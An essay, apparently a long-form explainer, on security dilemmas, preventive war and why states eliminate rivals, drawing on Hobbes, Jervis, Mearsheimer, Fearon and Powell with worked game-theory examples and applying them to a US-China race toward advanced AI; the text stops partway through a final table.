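# Security dilemmas and the elimination of rivals in the development of transformative technologies

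## Rivals, security and technologies that shift power

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only state with atomic bombs, and its leaders could consider whether to let the Soviet Union catch up. Gentile (2000) records in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that some officers and officials wanted to strike first, but preventive war never became official policy. The historian David Holloway dates the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, this was far sooner than Washington had thought possible.

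That episode illustrates a general claim about politics, that actors who want only to be safe may still remove others who could become dangerous to them. They may do so even if a rival has no hostile plan, because it could one day be strong and nobody can guarantee how it will use its strength. The claim covers both foreign states and independent sources of power at home, meaning any person, group, firm or region with force, money, information or technology that the ruler does not control.

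The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of the argument in *Leviathan* (1651). Someone who farms good land has to expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his life or liberty. Whoever takes it then faces the same danger from others. Since nobody can count on the restraint of others, Hobbes argued, the most reasonable way to protect oneself is to act first and master as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until one sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". He thought this was no more than self-preservation required. The argument also applies to weak rivals, because Hobbes held that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of allies.

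Elsewhere in the book Hobbes applied the same thought to kings, who try to make their power secure "at home by laws or abroad by wars". A ruler usually has courts, police and tax collectors at home, but not against a foreign state. But if a general with a loyal army agrees to obey the ruler, neither has a higher authority to appeal to if the other breaks the agreement.

The claim is best read as describing an incentive, which can be strong or weak and which other considerations often outweigh. Most states leave most neighbours alone most of the time, which they would not do if every possible future danger were a sufficient reason to act. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy points to Britain, which let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and to the United States itself, which did not use force to stop the Soviet Union and then China from getting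 nuclear weapons.

### Anarchy, power shifts and two kinds of attack

In the study of international relations, anarchy means the absence of an authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them from one another. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and live in peace for long periods, so the term does not imply chaos. But they have no police force to call when a treaty partner cheats, so each has to think about what the others might be able to do to it later.

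Power shifts give states reason to worry about the future. A power shift is a change over time in how well one side would do against another in a conflict. Some are slow, such as those caused by a growing population or economy, and others are sudden. Japan expected the trans-Siberian railway to let Russia use far more force in East Asia, and Levy counts that expectation among Japan's reasons for going to war in 1904. He also mentions Czechoslovakia's 1955 sale of arms to Egypt, which alarmed Israel. The usual statistical measures of national power, based on factors such as the size of armies and populations, capture sudden shifts poorly. A declining state can lose bargaining leverage and have to give way on matters it cares about even while it is still the stronger side.

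A state that fears such a shift may launch a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack, by contrast, responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. According to Levy, a preemptor does not want a war but thinks one is about to start anyway, while a preventer wants a war now because it expects a later one to go worse. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. On the interpretation Levy follows, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block the rise of Russia, yet they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that the other side would be blamed.

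### Transformative technology and advanced AI

A transformative technology is one that could change the distribution of military, economic or political power on a large scale. It can produce a jump of the kind just described, and if rivals cannot tell how large the jump will be, they have to base their plans on a guess. Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case, and advanced AI is the candidate that now gets the most attention.

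Three terms recur in discussions of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, though definitions vary enough that a few writers think it already exists. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this might work. AI systems would help develop their successors, which would be better at AI research and so help develop still more capable systems. The loop may extend to the design and manufacture of chips.

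Whether and when this will happen is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. More than half of the participants also saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within about five years. Sceptics answer that good ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which take time however clever the inventor is. Speed matters for relations between rivals because, as Levy notes, a fast shift leaves the declining side less time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement, and so makes force look better by comparison.

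As of October 2026 the United States and China lead in AI. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are behind them, but it is hard to judge how far, because, as Rendall and colleagues remark, AI capability cannot be counted the way planes or missiles can. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Governments treat AI as a security matter mainly because a lead in AI might become a military lead. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a guest commentary, raises the possibility that superintelligence could neutralise an opponent's nuclear deterrent, for instance through cyberattacks, although it argues that racing to build such a system would backfire. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission,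 which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" There is less evidence that China is racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is yet racing towards superintelligence. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports, which is odd behaviour for a country in a race.

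### What it means to eliminate a rival

Eliminating a rival here means ending its ability to compete. This can include outcomes in which the rival survives and even lives well.

The most extreme method is destruction. Rome's third war against Carthage, from 149 to 146 BCE, ended with the destruction of the city, as Kosmos Society's *The Punic Wars Part III* recounts. Disarmament leaves the rival in existence but takes away its weapons. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919, for example, limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade Germany an air force. Absorption makes the rival part of the victor, as when Prussia annexed the kingdom of Hanover in 1866 after Hanover had sided with Austria in that year's war. Unlike the other methods, absorption adds the rival's people and wealth to the victor's strength, which gives third parties more reason to worry.

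Another approach is to deny a rival means of power it does not yet have, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. American controls on exports of AI chips and models are also a form of denial if, as AI Frontiers says, their purpose was to starve other would-be AI superpowers of critical hardware and software. The boundary between such controls and ordinary competition is blurred. Outspending a rival leaves it free to compete, and a rule that delays it by a few months is closer to that than to elimination, unlike a rule that shuts it out permanently.

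Rivals can recover from the milder forms, as Germany did when it openly rearmed in 1935. Levy makes the same point about preventive strikes. If the target can rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to be worth the risk. A state may turn to a harsher form after a mild one wears off. Carthage lost nearly all its warships under the peace of 201 BCE but grew prosperous again in the decades that followed, and Rome then returned to destroy it.

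Rulers have much the same options at home. A ruler troubled by a regional strongman can kill him, disband his troops, bring him into the government or cut off his revenue.

### Fear, ambition and the wish to stay in office

The central claim is about fear, but fear is only one of the motives for removing a rival. Hobbes named gain, safety and reputation as three causes of quarrel. Gain and reputation both count as ambition here, because in both cases the attacker wants more than security. A ruler's wish to stay in office is a separate motive, because what keeps a ruler in office can weaken the state. Hobbes did not list it separately, perhaps because he was thinking of individuals and then of kings, for whom the state's power and their own were nearly the same.

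A remedy for one motive may do nothing for another. A frightened state might accept a reliable assurance about its rival's weapons, but an ambitious one would take the assurance and carry on anyway, so other states would have to resist it. If a ruler is motivated by fear of his own generals, foreign governments can do little about it.

Hobbes argued that because some people enjoy conquest and take it further than their security requires, others who would have been content within modest bounds must expand as well, since they could not survive for long on defence alone. An observer who saw only the conquests could not tell which people were seeking security and which enjoyed conquest.

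People have argued since antiquity over whether Rome destroyed Carthage for security or for domination. The Greek historian Polybius reported that some Greeks thought the Romans wise to destroy a city that had constantly disputed their supremacy and might do so again. Others saw a lust for domination like that of Athens and Sparta before them. In the fifth century CE, the Christian writer Orosius complained that he had searched diligently for the cause of the war and could find it nowhere, in a passage quoted in Vogel-Weidemann's *Carthago delenda est*. The modern historian Adrian Goldsworthy, cited by Kosmos Society, considers the war pure aggression. He argues that the Romans provoked it on purpose and that their negotiators exploited Carthage's willingness to make concessions. In the ancient accounts, Carthage had even handed over its arms before Rome made its final demand, that the inhabitants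 abandon the city. This is strong evidence against any fear of an immediate attack, but weaker evidence against a longer-term fear, because Carthage had recovered once before.

### Evidence that separates the motives

How an actor responds to a safer alternative is perhaps the most useful evidence of whether it is moved by fear or ambition. If a rival offers terms that would remove the danger but leave the rival standing, such as disarmament under inspection, a fearful actor has a reason to accept and an ambitious one has a reason to refuse. But a fearful actor may also refuse if it doubts that the terms will hold, so one has to ask whether that doubt was reasonable at the time. What the actor does after winning is also evidence, because a fearful actor should be able to stop once no serious danger remains, although a nervous government will usually see a new one.

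The choice of target also helps to identify a ruler's motive. A ruler who fears for the state tends to target whoever could grow dangerous, even if there is little to gain from beating them, while one with ambitions for it tends to target whoever has something worth taking, even if they are harmless. A ruler anxious about his office goes after people who could replace him. The clearest sign of this last motive is a removal that weakens the state, such as dismissing able generals while a foreign enemy is arming, since neither fear for the state nor ambition on its behalf would be a reason to do that.

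The timing of an attack is weaker evidence of its motive than it seems. An attack just before a rival completes a weapon or a railway suggests that leaders feared the rival, and an attack during a domestic crisis suggests that they feared losing office. But an attacker with any motive prefers to strike when it expects to win easily, and leaders often face trouble at home and abroad in the same year.

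Public statements deserve the least weight as evidence of motive, because almost everyone who attacks claims to be defending himself. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an American report on the bombing of Japan, argued in it that an enemy who builds a force meant for one's eventual destruction has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force is defence. Gentile notes that this wording presents an offensive as defence. According to Levy, American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as their main rationale for war in 1991 and especially in 2003, but this does not show how far they shared those fears. Private records from before the decision, such as intelligence estimates, minutes and letters, are better evidence because the people who wrote them had no public to persuade.

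Even private records can mislead, because someone else may have manufactured the fear they accurately record. Rendall and colleagues describe past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They see a resemblance in the talk of an American race with China over AI, much of it promoted by technology industry lobbyists. A leader who believes an inflated estimate still acts from fear, but whoever supplied the estimate benefits.

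The wish to stay in office is probably the hardest of the motives to assess, because it can encourage war or discourage it. A war against a foreign rival might rally support. But according to research that Levy considers strong, democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to fall from power after losing a war, and the consequences of waiting can fall on their successors. A democratic leader who wants to stay in office therefore has a reason to leave the rival alone.

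Most real cases will involve both fear and ambition. Levy, who has studied preventive war for decades, can think of none in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself to cause the war. It is therefore often better to ask whether the actor would have done the same thing without one of these motives than to ask which one was responsible. For some cases, very likely including Carthage, we can't answer that question from the surviving evidence.

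## How one state's search for security threatens another

A state can fear a neighbour that wants nothing from it, because the neighbour's precautions may look like preparations for war. In a security dilemma, steps that make one state safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) and traced the problem to anarchy, in which groups fear attack, domination or annihilation and so gather power. That frightens other groups, who prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins. Herz thought this had happened for most of recorded history, among individuals and leaders as well as groups, and he saw the early Cold War as an extreme case.

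The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament in the same year. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he argued that people at war see only the enemy's sins, while historians writing long afterwards often see a conflict between one "half-right" that was perhaps too wilful and another that was perhaps too proud. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, but Herz disagreed.

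Later writers mostly use the version in political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which asks when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. Jervis notes that a householder can put bars on the windows and alarm only burglars, but states rarely have such harmless precautions. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever Britain intended.

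### From one state's arms to the other's reply

Suppose that two neighbours, A and B, are both content with their borders. A cannot be sure that B will stay content, since B's government may change. A therefore buys tanks, which can be used to defend a border or to cross it. B's leaders know that they have no plan to attack and assume that A's leaders know it too. They conclude that A has nothing to defend itself against and must be planning an attack, so B buys tanks as well. A's leaders make the same mistake by assuming that their own peaceful aims are obvious. They take B's purchase as proof of hostility and buy more tanks. Both states have spent money without becoming safer, and each has more reason to suspect the other than it did at the start.

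Jervis found this reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. But a frightened Soviet Union would have objected to NATO just as an aggressive one would, so Washington could not tell from the objection which one it faced.

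This mistake makes the spiral worse, but the spiral can happen without it. A's leaders might understand that B could be frightened and still not know whether it is. Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, therefore describes the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral. Sympathy for the other side's fears does not always help. Jervis thought that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany, but Germany was aggressive and the policy was disastrous.

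### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis used two simple games to show what makes restraint more or less likely. One of them, the stag hunt, comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. For states, catching the stag corresponds to mutual restraint in arming. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to a state for each combination of choices.

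| | The other restrains | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| **The state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **The state arms** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. Let *p* be one state's estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, while arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is better only if *p* is above 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60% should arm, even though it would prefer that nobody did. The other state is making the same calculation, so it may arm merely because it suspects that the first doubts its restraint.

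Now suppose that a state that shows restraint while the other arms gets −4 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%. Jervis considered this loss the strongest driver of the dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island and had time to react. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states. Americans debating the hydrogen bomb also disagreed about how vulnerable their country was. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would be catastrophic.

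Other changes make restraint easier. If an arms race is so ruinous that each state gets only 1 from it, the threshold in the original game falls from 2/3 to 1/2. It also falls to 1/2 if a state that arms alone gets 2 instead of 3, perhaps because conquered territory would be expensive to hold. Inspection can raise *p* because it gives each side some warning of what the other is doing.

If a state gets 5 by arming alone, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Arming gives a state 5 instead of 4 if the other restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if the other arms, so arming is always better, however much the states trust each other. Both arm and get 2, though both could have had 4. Unlike in the stag hunt, each state wants to exploit the other as well as to protect itself.

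Even then, states can cooperate if they interact repeatedly. A state that cheats gains 1 in the current round but loses 2 in every later round if the other responds by arming permanently. With these payoffs, mutual restraint can last if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. Jervis similarly recommended breaking large bargains into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Relying on future rounds works badly against a rival that could win outright in a single round, since a state that has lost its army cannot retaliate. AI developers face a related problem if they would slow down only if their competitors did.

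Governments sometimes overlook the best outcome. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

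### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis also argued that whether one state's gain in security reduces another's depends on two things. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The other is whether states can tell offensive arms and policies from defensive ones. Together they produce four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
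|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains but is milder, and peaceful states can often be safe together |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed; states get some warning of it | Doubly stable: peaceful states can defend themselves without alarming anyone |

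The balance between offence and defence affects how an arms race develops. If $50 of defence cancels $100 of attacking force, each reply can be half the size of the purchase that prompted it, and the race dies out. If it takes $200, each reply has to be bigger than the last. The balance also affects crises, because a state that expects the first blow to decide a war risks defeat if it waits to see whether its neighbour is bluffing.

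When offensive and defensive weapons are visibly different, peaceful states can also recognise one another by what they buy, and they get warning when an aggressor starts to acquire the means of attack. Forts are the clearest example of defensive arms, because they cannot move into enemy territory. Russia's broad railway gauge hindered invaders, though it would have hindered a Russian invasion of its neighbours too. But many weapons are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt needed them to cover its advancing troops when it attacked Israel in 1973.

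Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and those beliefs may be wrong. Before 1914, European governments expected short wars that the attacker would win, so they armed heavily and planned to mobilise first. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if governments had understood this, Europe would have been doubly stable in the first decade of the twentieth century.

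Nuclear weapons can belong to any of the four worlds, depending on how states deploy them. No state can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, but a state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, can make aggression suicidal. Jervis treated this as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because both sides can have the capability at the same time and it is relatively inexpensive to maintain. If both rely on missile submarines that nobody can find, offensive and defensive arms can also be told apart, because hunting submarines requires different equipment. This is the doubly stable world, at least for defence of the homeland. Good submarine-hunting technology would remove the defensive advantage, but the two kinds of arms would still be distinguishable.

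Land-based missiles are more ambiguous, because they can destroy an enemy's missiles as well as its cities. If they are well protected and carry one warhead each, an attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys, and the dilemma is fairly mild. Vulnerable missiles with several independently aimed warheads bring back the doubly dangerous world, because one missile can destroy several of the enemy's. Under deterrence, a shield for cities can alarm a rival more than extra missiles would, because a state that had one might attack without fearing retaliation. The Soviet Union could not rely on nuclear deterrence until it had a bomb with which to retaliate.

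AI is harder to classify, but its offensive and defensive uses mostly look alike. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and the data centre running it looks the same from outside whichever it does. Jervis expected states to get warning of aggression because offensive weapons usually take time to build and are hard to hide. A government could turn an existing AI model to a new purpose much faster, and outsiders would see little of the change.

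It is less clear whether AI favours offence or defence. Defenders can search their own code for flaws before an attacker reaches it, but they then have to install the repairs everywhere, while the attacker needs only one gap. Jervis considered weapons that depend on surprise almost always offensive, and a secret software flaw fits that description because it loses its value once the victim learns of it. Whether second-strike forces would survive matters more. If they do, nuclear-armed rivals in AI are probably in the milder world, where offensive and defensive arms look alike but defence, in the form of deterrence, has the advantage. If superintelligence could neutralise those forces, the doubly dangerous world would better describe their situation. Nobody has shown that present AI can disarm a nuclear power, so the milder world seems the better fit for now. However, governments that expect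 this to change may act as if it already had.

### Does the dilemma lead to elimination?

So far the dilemma explains why rivals arm, but not why one would eliminate the other. It gives a peaceful state a reason to do so only if attacking would make that state safer than building more arms or reaching an agreement. Jervis thought this happened when a state could be secure only by expanding. In 1799, for example, the French government believed that only an offensive would protect the Republic and the friendly regimes around it. But it aimed to split the enemy coalition by forcing some members to make a separate peace, not to eliminate them. Jervis associated elimination with periods when conquest is easy. In these periods, he wrote, states destroy their feudal barons at home and expand abroad.

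The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks the pressure is much more general. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he starts from five premises:

1. States live under anarchy.
2. Great powers always have some ability to hurt one another.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is the main goal of states, because they cannot pursue any other goal without it.
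5. States think rationally about how to survive, though they may have poor information.

Mearsheimer infers from these premises that great powers fear one another, can rely only on themselves, and are safest when they are much stronger than everyone else. They should therefore take power from rivals whenever they would gain more than they lose, and they have no reason to stop until they dominate. He does not expect any state to dominate the whole world, because it is hard to send armies across oceans. A state's realistic aim is to dominate its own region and stop other states from dominating theirs. This position is called offensive realism.

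Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz and Glaser accept much of this starting point but reject the conclusion. One weak point is the step from uncertainty to fear. In the stag hunt above, a state needs to be more than two-thirds confident in its rival, which is far from certain. Mearsheimer's conclusion follows only if the loss from misplaced trust is enormous. If that loss were 100 instead of 4, the threshold would be about 99%, which hardly any rival could meet. Mearsheimer's argument therefore depends largely on whether a state that trusts wrongly would lose a province or cease to exist.

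Waltz's main objection is that bids for dominance provoke balancing, in which other states arm and form alliances against the one that threatens them. A state that tries to dominate may therefore end up less secure. Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany both faced coalitions that eventually defeated them. Milder expansion can also make other states less willing to cooperate. Jervis notes that Bismarck had this trouble after 1871 because other powers remembered his earlier wars. Mearsheimer replies that balancing is often slow, since each state would rather have others do the fighting. Three of the coalitions against Napoleon fell apart before he was beaten. Mearsheimer also points to the United States, which came to dominate its own hemisphere and has been unusually secure there.

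Glaser adds that states can signal restraint by doing things that an aggressor would be unwilling to do, such as buying mainly defensive weapons or accepting limits on offensive ones. The Washington naval agreements of 1922 came close to this. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which made it harder for either to attack the other. Offensive realists answer that many weapons can be used for both attack and defense, and that even a fort can help an aggressor. In 1936, according to Churchill, the German foreign minister said that the countries of central Europe would change their foreign policies once German fortifications kept France out of Germany. A signal also cannot bind the next government, which is part of the commitment problem.

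Defensive realists seem to have the better argument when a bid for dominance takes years and other states can see it coming. Their argument is weaker if a technology might let one state win before the others can combine against it. Balancing against a rival takes time, and a state can safely believe a rival's signal of peaceful intent only if it would survive being wrong. But the prospect of such a technology would also give rivals a reason to act before anyone had it.

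### Military spending and war since 1948

If arming often set off spirals that ended in war, countries would fight more in the years after they raised their military spending. In *Military Spending and War*, the economists Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) looked for this pattern in 161 countries over 75 years. They counted a country as in conflict if it took part in fighting that involved at least one government and killed at least 25 people in battle that year. Their regressions compare each country with itself over time, remove changes common to all countries in a given year, and account for whether the country was already in conflict. They repeated the analysis for conflict up to 20 years later.

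Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant short-run effect of military spending on conflict. In the long run, a 12% rise in spending, the average size of a yearly change, was associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of conflict, from an average of 26%. Governments often arm because they expect a war, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so Benmelech and Monteiro regard their estimates as upper bounds. They also warn against reading the long-run estimates as causal, although elsewhere they write as if spending did cause the decline. The short-run result is less reassuring for the Cold War. When they used only the data up to a given year, the short-run association between spending and conflict was positive for cutoff years before 1997.

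Most of the conflicts were civil wars. The long-run decline was entirely in fighting between governments and non-state groups, and the country-level data showed no discernible effect on wars between states. A stronger army may therefore deter rebels but do little to deter foreign governments.

The test on pairs of countries is more relevant to the security dilemma. Benmelech and Monteiro took pairs that had been in conflict since 1948 and added their military budgets together. Higher joint spending had no significant effect on direct war between the two countries at any point in the next 20 years. It was associated with less conflict only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as helping the other country's enemies. By that broader measure, an 11% rise in joint spending was followed by a fall of about 5% in the chance of conflict ten years later. They write in their abstract that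 spending causes a decrease in conflict between states, but their result for direct war doesn't support so strong a claim. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

These results count against the idea that arming usually leads to war within a few years. They are much weaker evidence about spirals, because the study measured conflict and not whether rivals armed in reply. Two states that raced for decades without fighting would appear in the data as peaceful. Adding their budgets together also hides which state was responding to the other. An average over so many countries could miss a few severe rivalries of the kind Jervis had in mind, where attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell a rival's precautions from preparations for war. A better test would pick out those rivalries and check whether each side's spending rose after the other's.

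## Why a state may attack a rival before it grows stronger

Fear of a rival explains why a state arms, but in a war both sides lose lives and money that they would have kept if they had agreed beforehand to the eventual settlement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states do not simply make that agreement. He thought that the usual accounts, including the security dilemma, give a state reasons to fight without explaining why two states could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

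Fearon illustrated the puzzle with two players who have to divide $100. They can instead go to war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each player on average, so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30. The same holds for states. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, the prize is worth 1, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B respectively. A prefers any share above *p* − c_A to fighting, and B would rather let A have any share below *p* + c_B than fight. The gap between these limits, called the bargaining range, equals the combined cost of the war.

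States may fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has an incentive to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia that the Japanese army was good. Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and Japan would have spoiled its plan for winning by explaining it. If this were the only cause of war, war should become less likely as rivals learn about each other. But Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to let him have it.

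The other reason is the commitment problem, which is that a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. A deal that both states like now gives the rival little protection if the growing state will be able to break it later.

### A two-period example

The models of Fearon and Powell can be reduced to two periods. A declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each period, such as the revenue of a disputed province. The declining state either attacks or offers the rising state a share, which the rising state can accept or reject by going to war. Whoever wins a war in the first period takes both prizes. The example uses these terms:

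- *p* is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, and *p′* is its chance in the second period.
- c_D and c_R are the costs of a war to the declining and the rising state, in the same units as the prize.
- *d* is the discount factor, meaning how much a prize of 1 in the second period is worth in the first.

It is easiest to start with the second period. The rising state could then get *p′* − c_R by fighting, so the declining state offers it exactly that and keeps 1 − *p′* + c_R. In the first period, the most that the declining state can get peacefully is the whole prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *d*(1 − *p′* + c_R) to it. An immediate war is worth (1 − *p*)(1 + *d*) − c_D. Comparing the two, the declining state prefers war when

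*d*(*p′* − *p*) > *p* + c_D + *d*·c_R

The left side is the share of the second prize that the declining state loses because of the power shift, valued in the first period. The right side is what it gives up by attacking. With probability *p*, it loses a first prize that it could have had peacefully, and it loses c_D in the fighting. It also gives up *d*·c_R, the little extra it could have kept in the second period because the rising state is reluctant to fight.

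Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the discount factor is 0.95 and a war costs each state 0.1. The left side is then 0.57 and the right side 0.395, so the declining state attacks. If war would instead cost the declining state 0.4, the right side rises to 0.695 and that state stays at peace.

With the lower cost, both states would still prefer a treaty to war. If the rising state gave up the whole first prize and promised to take only 0.4 of the second, the declining state would get 1.57 in total, compared with 1.46 from war, and the rising state would get 0.38, compared with 0.29. But in the second period the rising state can get 0.7 by fighting, and no court will stop it from demanding that much. Both states know this at the start, so the declining state can't rely on the promise.

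In this example, the declining state knows that the rising state has no hostile plan, and there would be no war in the second period. As Fearon puts it, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to gain great leverage over Washington.

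Fearon also applies the argument to 1914. Austria and Germany feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, and Russia might have been glad to promise restraint to avoid an attack. But once Russia's army had grown, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever its leaders had intended earlier. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

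### What the result depends on

The declining state gains from attacking early only because victory has lasting effects. If the winner of the first war took only the first prize and the loser then recovered in full, the declining state would have nothing to gain by fighting early.

Whether the declining state attacks also depends on which state makes the offers. The example lets the declining state make them, which favours peace, whereas Fearon lets the rising state make them. If the rising state made the offers in the example, the declining state would attack even when the war cost it 0.4. It would be too weak in the second period to refuse any demand and would get nothing, so peace would be worth at most 1 to it, compared with 1.16 for war.

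The speed of the shift in power matters because the rising state can concede only a limited amount in any one period. Powell's rule is that bargaining fails if what the rising state can expect from fighting increases in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, they would save 0.2, the combined cost of the war. Fighting is worth 0.29 to the rising state in the first period and 0.7 in the second, or 0.665 when discounted to the first. The increase is therefore 0.375, which is more than 0.2. Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, where a faction that expects to grow stronger also cannot make a believable promise to its opponents.

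A loan to the rising state might avert the war. To match what the declining state expects from fighting, the rising state would have to give it the whole first-period prize plus another 0.175. The rising state would be willing to do this because it values peace much more than war, but it can't pay the extra 0.175 until the second period. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) formalizes this by adding a bond market to the bargaining model. It concludes that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, because compensation becomes more expensive, and reports supporting evidence from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992.

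The rising state could also give away part of its future strength. European powers sometimes did this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a state that gained territory let its rivals take some too. Fearon interprets this custom, known as compensation, as a way of making preventive war less attractive. But a concession can itself shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both would have liked to avoid.

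An advantage for whoever strikes first creates a similar problem, even if neither side is growing stronger over time. Suppose that state A has a 0.7 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.4 chance if its rival does, and that war costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value. A will strike unless it has at least 0.6 of the prize, and its rival will strike unless A has at most 0.5, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that this had caused many wars by itself. European leaders put great faith in striking first in July 1914, but they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

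Powell adds a reason for war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer to fight once and be rid of the expense. If the yearly discount factor is 0.95, an army that costs 0.05 a year has a total present cost of 1. A war certain to make that army unnecessary would be worth fighting if it cost less than 1. This argument comes closer than most of the theory to explaining why a state would want to eliminate a rival it could deter.

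### When the rival can choose whether to arm

The argument so far assumes that a state cannot control its own rise, which is reasonable if the cause is population growth. But Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government can choose not to make.

In their model, one state, the target, decides whether to start a weapons programme, and the other can attack before the weapons are ready. If the other state can see the target's choice, there is no war. When the weapons would matter enough to be worth a war to prevent, the target doesn't start a programme because it knows the other state would attack. When they would matter less, the target may arm, but the other state tolerates it.

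This changes if the target can arm in secret. Suppose that the weapons would gain the target 0.5 in later bargaining and cost it 0.1 to develop, and that a preventive war would cost the potential attacker 0.2. The attacker detects half of all programmes and never has a false alarm. If it attacked only when it had evidence, the target would arm, since an even chance of gaining 0.5 is worth more than 0.1. But if the target always armed, the attacker would strike even without evidence. The target would then gain nothing by arming and would stop, and the attacker would no longer have a reason to strike. Because each state would exploit a fixed policy by the other, the only stable outcome is for the target to arm some of the time and for the attacker to sometimes strike without evidence.

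The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix give these results for the example:

| Chance of detecting a programme | Target arms | Attack when there is no evidence | War of any kind | Share of wars that hit a target that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
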